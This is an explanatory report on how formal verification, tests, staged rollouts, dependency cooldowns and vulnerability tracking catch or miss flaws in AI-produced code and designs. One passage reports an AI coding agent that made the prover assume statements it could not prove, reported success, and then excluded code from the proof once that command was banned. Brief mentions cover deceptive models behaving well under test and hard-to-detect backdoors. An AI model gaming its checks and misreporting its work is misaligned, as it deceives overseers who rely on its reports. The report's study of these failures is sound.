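# Provenance, monitoring and recall for AI-produced code and designs: what they add to checks before release

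## What can a check before release miss?

An artifact is a lasting product of an AI system, such as a program, a protein sequence or a chip layout, that other people use. Most artifacts have to pass some check before release, called a release gate. For example, engineers run a test suite against a program, a colleague reads the code, a supplier screens a sequence before making it, or a proof checker confirms that a program meets a mathematical specification. An escaped flaw is one that was present at release and that the gate did not stop. A post-release measure is anything that limits the harm afterwards, from releasing to a few users first to withdrawing the artifact.

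Checking an AI system's products differs from checking its actions. If an AI agent proposes a bank transfer, a supervisor can check it against the current balance and then check the next one separately, so a wrong judgement affects only one transfer. A program goes through its check once, before release, and may then run for ten years on thousands of machines, with inputs that nobody had in mind during the check.

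*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that shows how a safety guarantee weakens the longer a system runs. If the assumptions behind a safety proof are wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9999% for one step but about 37% for a million steps, and a busy server can handle a million requests in a day. The true probability may be well above the lower bound, because a wrong assumption does not always lead to harm. But every copy of a program shares the same wrong assumptions, so when one copy fails, others are likely to fail too.

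### Guaranteed safe AI, the strictest gate

The same paper describes what is probably the strictest check before release in the AI safety literature. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, including what its makers are unsure of. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The strongest certificate is a proof that holds for every input. If nobody can find a proof, the certificate may instead give an upper bound on the probability of harm.

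The guarantee covers only what the world model and the specification cover. For some programs, that is nearly everything. A sorting routine works if its output is its input in the right order, and proving this takes no model of the outside world. But harm depends on what happens after the output leaves the machine. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications of a few tractable properties, and most verified software today is roughly at that level.

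Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is a fair answer to someone who would rather rely on tests, but the model still omits just as much. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by proposing that the relevant parts of the world model be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs, so some work remains after release.

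### Four ways past the gate

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued in *Deployment corrections* that some catastrophic risks from AI models appear only after deployment. They argued that tools for assessing risk were immature and that the range of possible uses was too broad to cover. Some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers, and some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well during it. People also find ways to get more out of a model once it is in use, which no earlier assessment could have covered. Much of this also applies to the code and designs that models produce, whose flaws get past a check before release in four main ways.

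A check before release can miss a harm that the specification omits. For example, cryptographic code can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key if its running time varies with the key. Philipp (2026) points out in *The Prover Is the Judge* that no proof of functional correctness detects such a leak.

A sound check can become outdated when the environment changes. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on similar roads. Other drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so that the estimate no longer holds even though the car hasn't changed.

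Parts that each work as designed can also fail when combined. Chapar, a research database with a machine-checked proof of correctness, is built on a published algorithm that assumes a reliable network. But its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that a duplicated message could overwrite new data with old, so that a user could see the reply to a request but not the request.

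Other flaws have no effect until a particular input or machine triggers them. These flaws can be accidental. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges a bug in a fallback routine that never ran on the modern Arm processors used in testing. They can also be planted and designed to stay unnoticed. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors in AI models that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

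### Bugs in verified software

Even a strong check, such as a machine-checked proof, can miss bugs. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems with such proofs, including Chapar, that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specification. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular.

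The bugs were still serious. Several crashed servers, one let a client inject commands, and two of those in the tools could make the verifier pass an incorrect program. Knowing where the bugs were helped the team build a testing toolkit that skips the verified code and tests its boundaries. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Those systems were research prototypes written by people. AI agents now write both code and proofs, and the flaws turn up in much the same places. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in the language Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that its author had another AI agent attack the program with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory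 errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. This code uses the file size stated in the header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes exhausts the memory and crashes the program. The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to a tiny number. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program tries to read a vast amount of data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the bug.

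*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen develops libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that no bugs had so far turned up in its verified code, but that was before the paper's last revision in June.

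HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, has a record closer to the usual pattern. Bhargavan reports that its developers found bugs in the specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which has 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines of verified output.

Philipp's experiment is the most informative for AI-written code, because it records which check caught what. AI agents wrote nearly all of a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines in all. The prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements it has to establish. For most modules these showed only that the code would not crash or read outside its memory. Real defects remained:

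- In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, the code packed two bits into each coefficient. That is right for the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. The proofs went through, and so did the standard tests for the smallest version.
- In SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The opening handshake still worked. The first encrypted message to an independent SSH program failed.

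Tests against published answers caught the FrodoKEM error, and a trial connection caught the SSH error, so neither reached users. A project whose only check before release was the proof would have shipped both.

The agent also tampered with the check. When it could not prove some statements, it inserted a command that makes the prover assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer caught this. After Philipp banned the command, the agent excluded stretches of code from the proof in many places. An automatic rule can't simply forbid such exclusions, because there are legitimate reasons to leave some code outside the proof.

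The checking tools themselves have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing exposed soundness bugs, which can let a wrong design pass, in major commercial equivalence checkers. Chip designers use these checkers to confirm that a circuit matches the program it came from, and they sign off designs based on the result. The vendors have since fixed the bugs, but a chip already made from a wrongly approved design would be much harder to fix.

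None of this work gives a rate of bugs per line, and investigators tend to search where they expect to find bugs. But they have found bugs in the specification, in the tools, and at the boundary between verified code and everything else often enough for the pattern to be useful.

### Flaw rates in AI-written code

Few programs are formally verified. Most AI-written code goes through tests, perhaps a scanner and perhaps a human reviewer. Published flaw rates for this code range from about 3% to nearly 70%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

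AI models often write insecure code in laboratory tests. For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, gave more than 100 models 80 short programming tasks. Each task was a function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. A model could complete each task securely or insecurely, and Veracode gave no hint that security mattered. The models chose the insecure way in 45% of cases. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average of 44%, and the best model in that round, GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the tasks.

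That average combines very different pass rates for different types of weakness. In the 2026 results, the models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of those on SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page, and 12% on log injection, where an attacker forges log entries. Each type has the same number of tasks, so a benchmark with only the cryptography and SQL injection tasks would have given a pass rate of about 85%. Veracode also tested the models without the tools, tests and reviewers that surround a working coding agent, as it acknowledges in its announcement *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

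Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, got similar results from four Claude models on 26 prompts that invite known weaknesses. Scanners found nothing wrong in 31% to 54% of first drafts, depending on the model. When the models repaired their code, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, which matters for anyone planning to rely on automatic patches after release.

Code in public repositories looks much cleaner. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned 7,703 files whose developers had credited an AI tool in a comment, and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. The sample may not be representative, because the files date from February 2024 or earlier, about 92% came from ChatGPT, and developers who credit their tools may be more careful than most. Many of the files also contain no code that could have a weakness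 a scanner recognises, whereas every Veracode task involves code that could.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports even lower rates. It compares pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents and from people between December 2024 and July 2025. Only 2.9% of the agents' requests contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. Kraishan searched for simple text patterns, which miss any flaw that depends on context, so the difference between agents and people is more informative than the rates themselves.

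All these figures describe code during or before a check before release, or code that may never have been checked. Reverts are a closer measure of the flaws that a check missed, because teams revert changes they have already accepted. Kraishan found that within 90 days teams had reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of changes from an agent called Devin. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, also reports differences between agents, with 32% fewer reverts than human code for Claude Code and 34% more for OpenHands. Reverts are a rough proxy, because teams revert changes for many reasons and never revert a flaw that nobody has noticed. Still, neither study supports the idea that accepted AI code is generally worse than accepted human code, which is some reason to think that experience with ordinary software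 carries over to AI-produced code.

By contrast, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found evidence that agents copy flaws already in a project. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety bug had once occurred, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. The share of secure answers was lower in the insecure version for all five models, by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

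The effect was much weaker where the agent did not need to read the existing code. In 96 tasks that asked for a new web application beside unrelated ones, the average result was 3.4 points lower when the existing applications were insecure than when there were none. Warnings about copying bugs reduced the effect in the C and C++ projects but did not remove it. When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance was not the main problem.

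Sun and colleagues picked places with a known history of bugs, so their percentages don't indicate how often agents write insecure code in general. Their results do show that agents can copy a flaw that a check missed into new code while it remains in the project. Patching the original then leaves the copies in place.

### From release to repair

O'Brien and colleagues proposed corrections that a developer can apply to an AI model after deployment: block certain users, cap the number of outputs, restrict features or uses, or shut the model down. All of them require the developer to control access. The proposal therefore leaves out openly released models, on which such restrictions are largely unenforceable. Similarly, the maker of a program that thousands of people have downloaded, or of a protein sequence in a published file, usually cannot cut off access to it.

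Limiting the harm from such an artifact depends on five things, which come roughly in this order. The first is exposure, the number of users the flaw reaches before anyone knows of it. The second is detection, when someone who can act learns of the flaw. Third, someone has to locate the copies, and fourth, someone has to produce a fix. The last is uptake, the share of deployed copies that have received the fix, which grows over time and may never reach 100%.

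The memory bug in Lean's runtime affected every version of Lean 4 and was present in any program that used the runtime to reserve memory for an array of bytes. One weekend of fuzzing uncovered it. When its finder described the bug, the proposed fix was still awaiting approval, and users had not begun to adopt the fix.

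## How much does a staged rollout catch?

In a staged rollout, the maker of a program releases a new version to a small share of users first and widens the release only if no problems appear. A flaw that appears early therefore reaches few people. Users can protect themselves in a similar way with a cooldown, a rule not to install a new version until it has been public for a set time.

Staged rollouts catch most faults that make a program crash, slow down or return errors. Cooldowns can block most known attacks in which someone publishes a malicious version of a popular package, because people usually discover them within days. Neither measure does much about an accidental security weakness that leaves the program working normally.

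### From the first group to everyone

Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe the procedure at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders:

1. The system starts two small groups of servers beside the main ones. The canary group runs the new version, and the baseline group runs the old one.
2. Both groups handle a small share of live orders.
3. The system compares the two groups on health signals such as failed requests, response times, memory use and crashes.
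4. If the canary does clearly worse on an important signal, the system automatically returns to the old version. Otherwise it gradually moves the remaining traffic to the new one.

The baseline group is needed because a newly started program behaves differently from one that has been running for days. Its cache is empty, for instance, so comparing a healthy new version with the main servers could make it look slow.

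A statistical test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For signals such as the share of failed requests, CloudKitchens uses Fisher's exact test, which gave useful results on small samples sooner than its original test. At first, any failed check caused a rollback, and unreliable signals led to many needless ones. Now only proven checks trigger an automatic rollback, while newer checks alert an engineer or just record the result.

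The size of the first group determines how many people a bad release affects before the rollback. Dauginis and Chen give the example of a service that handles 1,000 orders a minute. If 5% of orders go to the new version and the rollback takes three minutes, a bad release affects up to 150 customers, compared with up to 3,000 without staging.

### How many uses a trial needs

Suppose a fault strikes a share p of uses at random. The chance that n uses all avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 uses has only a 9.5% chance of showing the fault, and a trial of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance.

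The same formula gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after n fault-free uses. At 95% confidence, this is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30,000 fault-free uses, p is probably below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day.

These numbers are a best case, because they apply only if one failure is enough to raise the alarm. Real services always have some failures. Say that one request in 1,000 fails under the old version, and the new fault adds one failure in 10,000 requests. The increase has to stand out from the random variation in ordinary failures. A comparison needs about 2.3 million requests to each version to detect the increase 95% of the time while raising a false alarm for 5% of harmless releases.

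Releasing more often leaves fewer trial uses for each release. Suppose a service has a million uses a day and sends 1% of them to new versions. A single daily release gets 10,000 trial uses, which gives a 63% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault at least once. If AI agents help the team release ten times a day, and the releases are tested one at a time, each gets 1,000 uses and the chance drops to 9.5%. The team would need a larger first group to keep the 63% chance. The problem is worse for programs with few users. At 100 uses a day, collecting 30,000 trial uses takes 300 days even if every user joins the trial.

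### Faults that give no signal

A staged rollout catches a fault only if the fault changes something that the maker measures. A program that sends a copy of every customer's data to the wrong place can still answer each request correctly and on time. If the maker measures only errors and response times, a longer trial won't reveal the fault.

Most security weaknesses cause no errors in normal use, so a staged rollout is unlikely to reveal them unless someone attacks the software. These include cross-site scripting and log injection, on which AI models did worst in Veracode's tests. Some crashes are just as hard to find in a staged rollout. The 156-byte file that crashes lean-zip would show up only if somebody happened to submit such a file.

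A faulty new version can even look healthier than the one it replaces. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which a new version changed the format of shared data. The canary could read the new format but the old version couldn't, so the canary had fewer errors even though it was causing the failures. They also point out that if a developer deletes a function by mistake, the canary produces no measurements for it, so the system has nothing to compare. CloudKitchens now also monitors whole business operations that pass through several services, which catches some of these cases.

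### Results at Microsoft and CloudKitchens

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives detailed results for Microsoft's system for monitoring rollouts on Azure, its cloud service, and stopping bad ones. A new version first passes through three trial environments and then spreads region by region, starting with the less busy regions.

More than 300 rollouts took place on Azure every day, so Gandalf also has to work out which of them caused a given fault. It does this in three steps:

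- It forecasts the normal number of each type of fault from the previous 30 days, and flags a count more than four standard deviations away from the forecast.
- It checks what Azure had recently installed on the affected machines. A fault soon after an installation counts as evidence against that version. If the same fault was already occurring before the installation, that counts in the version's favour.
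- A classifier trained on past cases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs on Azure's machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100%, by which they mean that no bad rollout of this kind caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production.

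For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two alarms were false, and Gandalf missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 real faults, which is about 95% by the usual definition. It missed one fault because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component reported only a generic timeout, which was too little information to identify the fault.

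Most catastrophic faults on Azure appear within an hour of installation, and Gandalf can make a first decision in about five minutes. Because some faults take much longer to appear, Gandalf also runs a slower analysis over a 30-day window. One network update, for example, caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation because it had skipped the firmware for one hardware version. Other faults don't appear in the early groups at all. One appeared only when the rollout reached a region in the south of France, where another component was incompatible with the new version. Gandalf stopped that rollout after it had affected three customer subscriptions.

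People can still override a correct alarm. When Gandalf first stopped an update to one Azure service, the team responsible was sure the failures had another cause, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated and found that its update had caused the failures.

These are excellent results for faults that disturb a service. But the recall figures count only failures that somebody noticed, so they would omit a flaw that quietly leaked data. The results also date from before AI agents wrote much code, but this matters less because Gandalf measures how a program behaves, regardless of who wrote it.

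More recently, Dauginis and Chen reported that staged rollouts at CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, many of which could have affected users. The company caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while staged releases rose by only 28%. Dauginis and Chen credit improvements to the system, such as smaller first groups and better checks. They don't say how many releases there were in total or how many bad ones got through, so the share caught is unknown.

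CloudKitchens adopted staged rollouts because bad releases had triggered well over 75% of its outages, and engineers could take more than an hour to find and reverse one. Dauginis and Chen expect companies to want this protection more as AI writes more of their code. They write that careful human review has so far kept AI-written code from lowering quality at CloudKitchens. If AI produces more code than people can review carefully, staged rollouts will have to catch more of the faults.

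### Changes that skipped the stages

Some of the worst recent outages came from changes that were never staged. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running Falcon, its security software. The file listed attack patterns for Falcon to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Earlier test files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

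CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million machines had crashed.

Even a tiny first group would have revealed the CrowdStrike fault. It crashed almost every machine that loaded the file, so p was close to 1. A first group of one in 10,000 of the affected machines would have been 850 machines, and their crashes would have been obvious within minutes. But CrowdStrike did not stage these files, which it designed for fast responses to new attacks and did not class as code.

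Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Someone had to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. An automatic rollback would not have helped these machines, which is one more reason to keep the first group small. Ten days later, on July 29, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for these files, and customers can choose when to receive them.

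Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, had two global outages in late 2025. A data file for its bot detection software caused the first, on November 18, and a setting in its global configuration system caused the second, on December 5. Cloudflare already released software gradually, but these changes went to the whole network almost at once. In both cases, code failed on input it was not written to handle.

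In response, Cloudflare completed a series of changes in 2026. A new internal system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and rolls them back automatically. If a program cannot read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. Updates to Workers, the service that runs customers' own code, go first to customers who don't pay. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, but it has not published catch rates like Microsoft's. It also says it releases configuration gradually "in most cases", so some changes may still go out faster.

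Teams that let AI agents change production systems should stage other changes as well as code, such as edits to configuration files, because these can cause equally large outages.

### Cooldowns

A maker can stage a release only if it controls who receives each version. Open-source packages usually come from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript, and anyone can install a new version as soon as it appears there. Attackers exploit this by taking over a maintainer's account, publishing a malicious version, and relying on tools that automatically fetch the newest release.

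A user with a cooldown waits a few days after a release before installing it. Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, looked at ten software supply chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of them. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a similar review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, most of which a cooldown could have filtered out. Both reviews cover only attacks that were discovered, so they probably overstate the share of all attacks that a short wait would stop.

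The attack on axios in March 2026 shows how quickly an attack can unfold. Axios is a JavaScript package for sending web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. An attacker tricked its lead maintainer into installing malware during a fake online meeting and took over the maintainer's npm account. The times below come from Huntress, a security company, and from the maintainer's description of the attack, which *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length.

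| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 23:59 | The attacker publishes a malicious version of a small package, plain-crypto-js |
| March 31, 00:05 | An automated scanner from the company Socket flags that package as malware |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes a version of axios that installs plain-crypto-js |
| 00:23 | The first infection on a machine that Huntress monitors, 89 seconds after the axios release |
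| About 01:00 | Users report the attack on GitHub, and the attacker deletes their reports |
| 01:38 | Another axios developer contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes the malicious versions of axios |

The malicious package gave the attacker remote control of any machine that installed it. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an estimate of 600,000 installs in those three hours. Huntress saw 135 of its customers' machines contact the attacker's server.

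Socket's scanner flagged the planted package 16 minutes before the malicious axios release was published, but npm didn't remove the release until more than three hours after that warning. A one-day cooldown before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid it.

A cooldown in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, doesn't delay every install, though. It only delays the pull requests in which Dependabot proposes updates. Huntress thinks the first infections came from build systems and developers' machines that accept any recent version of axios and install it directly. To delay those installs, the user needs a cooldown in the package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages.

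By early 2026 the main package managers for JavaScript and several for Python offered a cooldown, though users usually had to switch it on. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Snyk, a security company, holds back its automatic upgrade proposals for 21 days, while the code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours.

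The default matters because few projects had chosen a cooldown themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular, active projects that use Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9%) adopted a cooldown in the ten months after GitHub introduced the option. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, although the study can't show that the attack caused them.

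None of the 135 projects had given up cooldowns altogether by the end of the study. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64% used seven days. Tanaka and colleagues could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security was a motive in 83 of them. Often the project was responding to a warning from an automated checking tool. Neither the study nor GitHub's review establishes whether three days or seven is better. A three-day delay would have been enough for axios, and for the malicious versions of the packages chalk and debug that were live for about two hours in September 2025.

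Cooldowns are much weaker against other flaws. GitHub acknowledges that they do little about dormant backdoors, and the one in the compression tool xz went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. Cooldowns also fail against accidental flaws. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives the example of Spring4Shell, a vulnerability in a Java framework that was already present in published versions and would have passed any cooldown. The bug in Lean's runtime had likewise been in every version of Lean 4. Most known flaws in AI-written code are accidental, so a cooldown mainly protects an AI-written program from malicious dependencies and does little about mistakes in the program itself.

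### The free-rider objection

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing a new release rely on others to get hacked first. Those who install it immediately act as unpaid testers. If the release is malicious, they are harmed, somebody notices, and the registry removes it before the cooldown ends for everyone else. On this view, the practice can't work for a whole community, because if everyone waited three days, the first victims would appear on the fourth.

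The usual reply is that automated scanners find malicious releases, and they can examine a package before anyone installs it. The axios attack mostly supports this. Socket's scanner raised its warning before the malicious axios release had any users. Desimone's *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* describes a second tool, built in an afternoon three days earlier, that also raised an alert.

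But victims helped too. Huntress began its investigation at 01:49 UTC after an analyst noticed the same suspicious program on already infected machines at several organisations. It is also unclear how the users who reported the attack at about 01:00 discovered it. Without victims, npm might have acted more slowly. Still, if everyone had used a three-day cooldown, npm would have had three days to respond to the scanner's warning instead of a few minutes.

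The reply is weaker for malware that scanners don't recognise. Datadog points out that tools such as its own GuardDog detect a malicious package only if they have rules for the signs it leaves. An attacker who first tests new malware against the public scanners may get past all of them, and then people might learn of the malware only from its early victims.

The article's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry would hold every new release for a few days before anyone except volunteer testers could install it. Scanners would run in the meantime, and the registry would tell all of a package's maintainers that a release was coming. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would also protect a developer who installs a package by hand and forgets about the project's cooldown.

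An upload queue is probably a better design than asking every project to set its own delay. But a queue also removes the early victims, so it can work only if scanners and volunteers find malicious releases without them. If they can, a cooldown that everyone uses would work too, which undercuts the stronger form of the objection. The unfairness remains as long as only some users wait, though defaults such as Dependabot's reduce it by reaching people who would never have changed the setting.

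### Waiting and patching fast

Waiting to install a new version can keep out a bad release, but it also delays fixes. Whether to wait depends on two risks. The first is the chance that the new version is harmful and that someone will discover this during the wait, multiplied by the harm it would do. The second is the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the old version during the wait, multiplied by the harm from that. The second risk is usually small for a routine update, but it can be much larger than the first once a serious flaw is public.

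For this reason GitHub exempts security updates from Dependabot's cooldown. The exemption depends on a published advisory that identifies the flaw. If a maintainer fixes a vulnerability without announcing it, the fix waits like any other release. A few of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied made their own exceptions, such as for cryptographic packages whose fixes they wanted immediately. Even with no cooldown, many users install fixes late.

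The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025 shows the danger of releasing a change everywhere without waiting. Cloudflare explained at the time that its engineers were trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They gradually rolled out a change that let Cloudflare's firewall inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which sends changes to the whole network within seconds. Switching off the tool triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes requests failed for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

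The engineers had staged the main change and skipped the stages only for a secondary settings change that looked harmless. They had good reason to hurry, since attackers could already exploit the React flaw. But the new setting broke requests immediately, so testing it for a few minutes on a small part of the network would probably have exposed the problem.

Microsoft handled a similar emergency by keeping the stages and watching them more closely. In early 2018 it had to quickly patch millions of Azure machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues report that they tuned Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible during this rollout and accepted more false alarms, because enough engineers were available to investigate every one.

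## How are flaws found once an artifact is in wide use?

Once a program has reached all its users, developers can no longer catch flaws in a small first group before the rest are exposed. The important measure is then detection time, the time from release until someone who can act on the flaw knows about it. Malicious packages are usually found within days, but an ordinary security vulnerability in open-source software typically stays in the code for several years.

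### Who notices what

The first sign of a flaw often comes from telemetry, the crash reports and usage figures that many programs send back to their makers. Telemetry shows crashes, errors and slowdowns, but gradual damage is easy to miss. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, describes faults in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that leak a little memory each time they run. Nobody may notice until the machine runs out of memory months later.

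Users can report problems that telemetry doesn't measure, such as a wrong total on an invoice. But they have to notice the problem and realise that the program caused it, and a data leak usually has no effect that they can see.

Outside researchers look for flaws that ordinary use would rarely trigger, but they spend much more time on some programs than on others. Qu found that bugs in Linux's drivers for CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for bugs in graphics code. Qu's explanation is that niche protocols get less testing, while graphics code probably benefits from dedicated fuzzing. A program that an AI agent writes for a single company may get no outside attention.

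Automated scanners and fuzzers can check every new version with little effort, but scanners find only the patterns they were built to detect, and fuzzers find only the faults their inputs happen to trigger. One Linux networking bug lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. To reproduce it, a developer had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

Vulnerability databases publicize flaws that others have found. The most widely used identifier is the CVE number, a unique label for each publicly known vulnerability. A database entry often appears after the fix. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, studied about 1,500 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and found that about 83% had a fix before they appeared in a public database. The median gap was 19 days. Maintainers often fix a security problem without labelling it as one.

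In February 2024, the Linux kernel's developers took over the numbering of its vulnerabilities (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026, *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*). A team of three or four senior engineers reviews every change to the stable versions and gives a CVE number to anything that fixes a weakness. Linux now has roughly ten times as many new vulnerability entries as before. The team assigns no severity ratings, because the danger depends on how each user runs the kernel, so users have to work out for themselves which entries matter.

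### Investigation after an attack

Investigators find some flaws only when they look into a break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to the intruder's detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean operatives worked as remote IT staff.

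Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who hide in edge devices, such as routers and the machines that run private networks. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Even so, the victim's own staff found the first evidence in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

Dwell time is a poor measure of how long a flaw has existed, because the flaw may have been in the software for years before the intruder used it. Only 32% of the intrusions began with an exploit, and many of the others began with stolen passwords or a deceptive phone call. An investigation may also fail to find the flaw. Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days, but many companies delete their logs after 90, so the record of how the intruders got in was gone by the time anyone noticed them.

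### How long vulnerabilities last

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used version histories to estimate how long about 5,400 vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The average was about four years, but it varied widely between projects, with two years for Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, and seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

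Later studies give a wide range of figures, partly because they count different things.

| Flaws counted | Time from introduction to fix | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in 11 C and C++ projects | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Linux vulnerabilities, counted once for each long-term version affected | Median 5.4 years | Przymus and colleagues |
| Linux bugs of all kinds | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 years | Qu |
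| Vulnerabilities in npm packages | Median 4.9 years | Robinson and colleagues |

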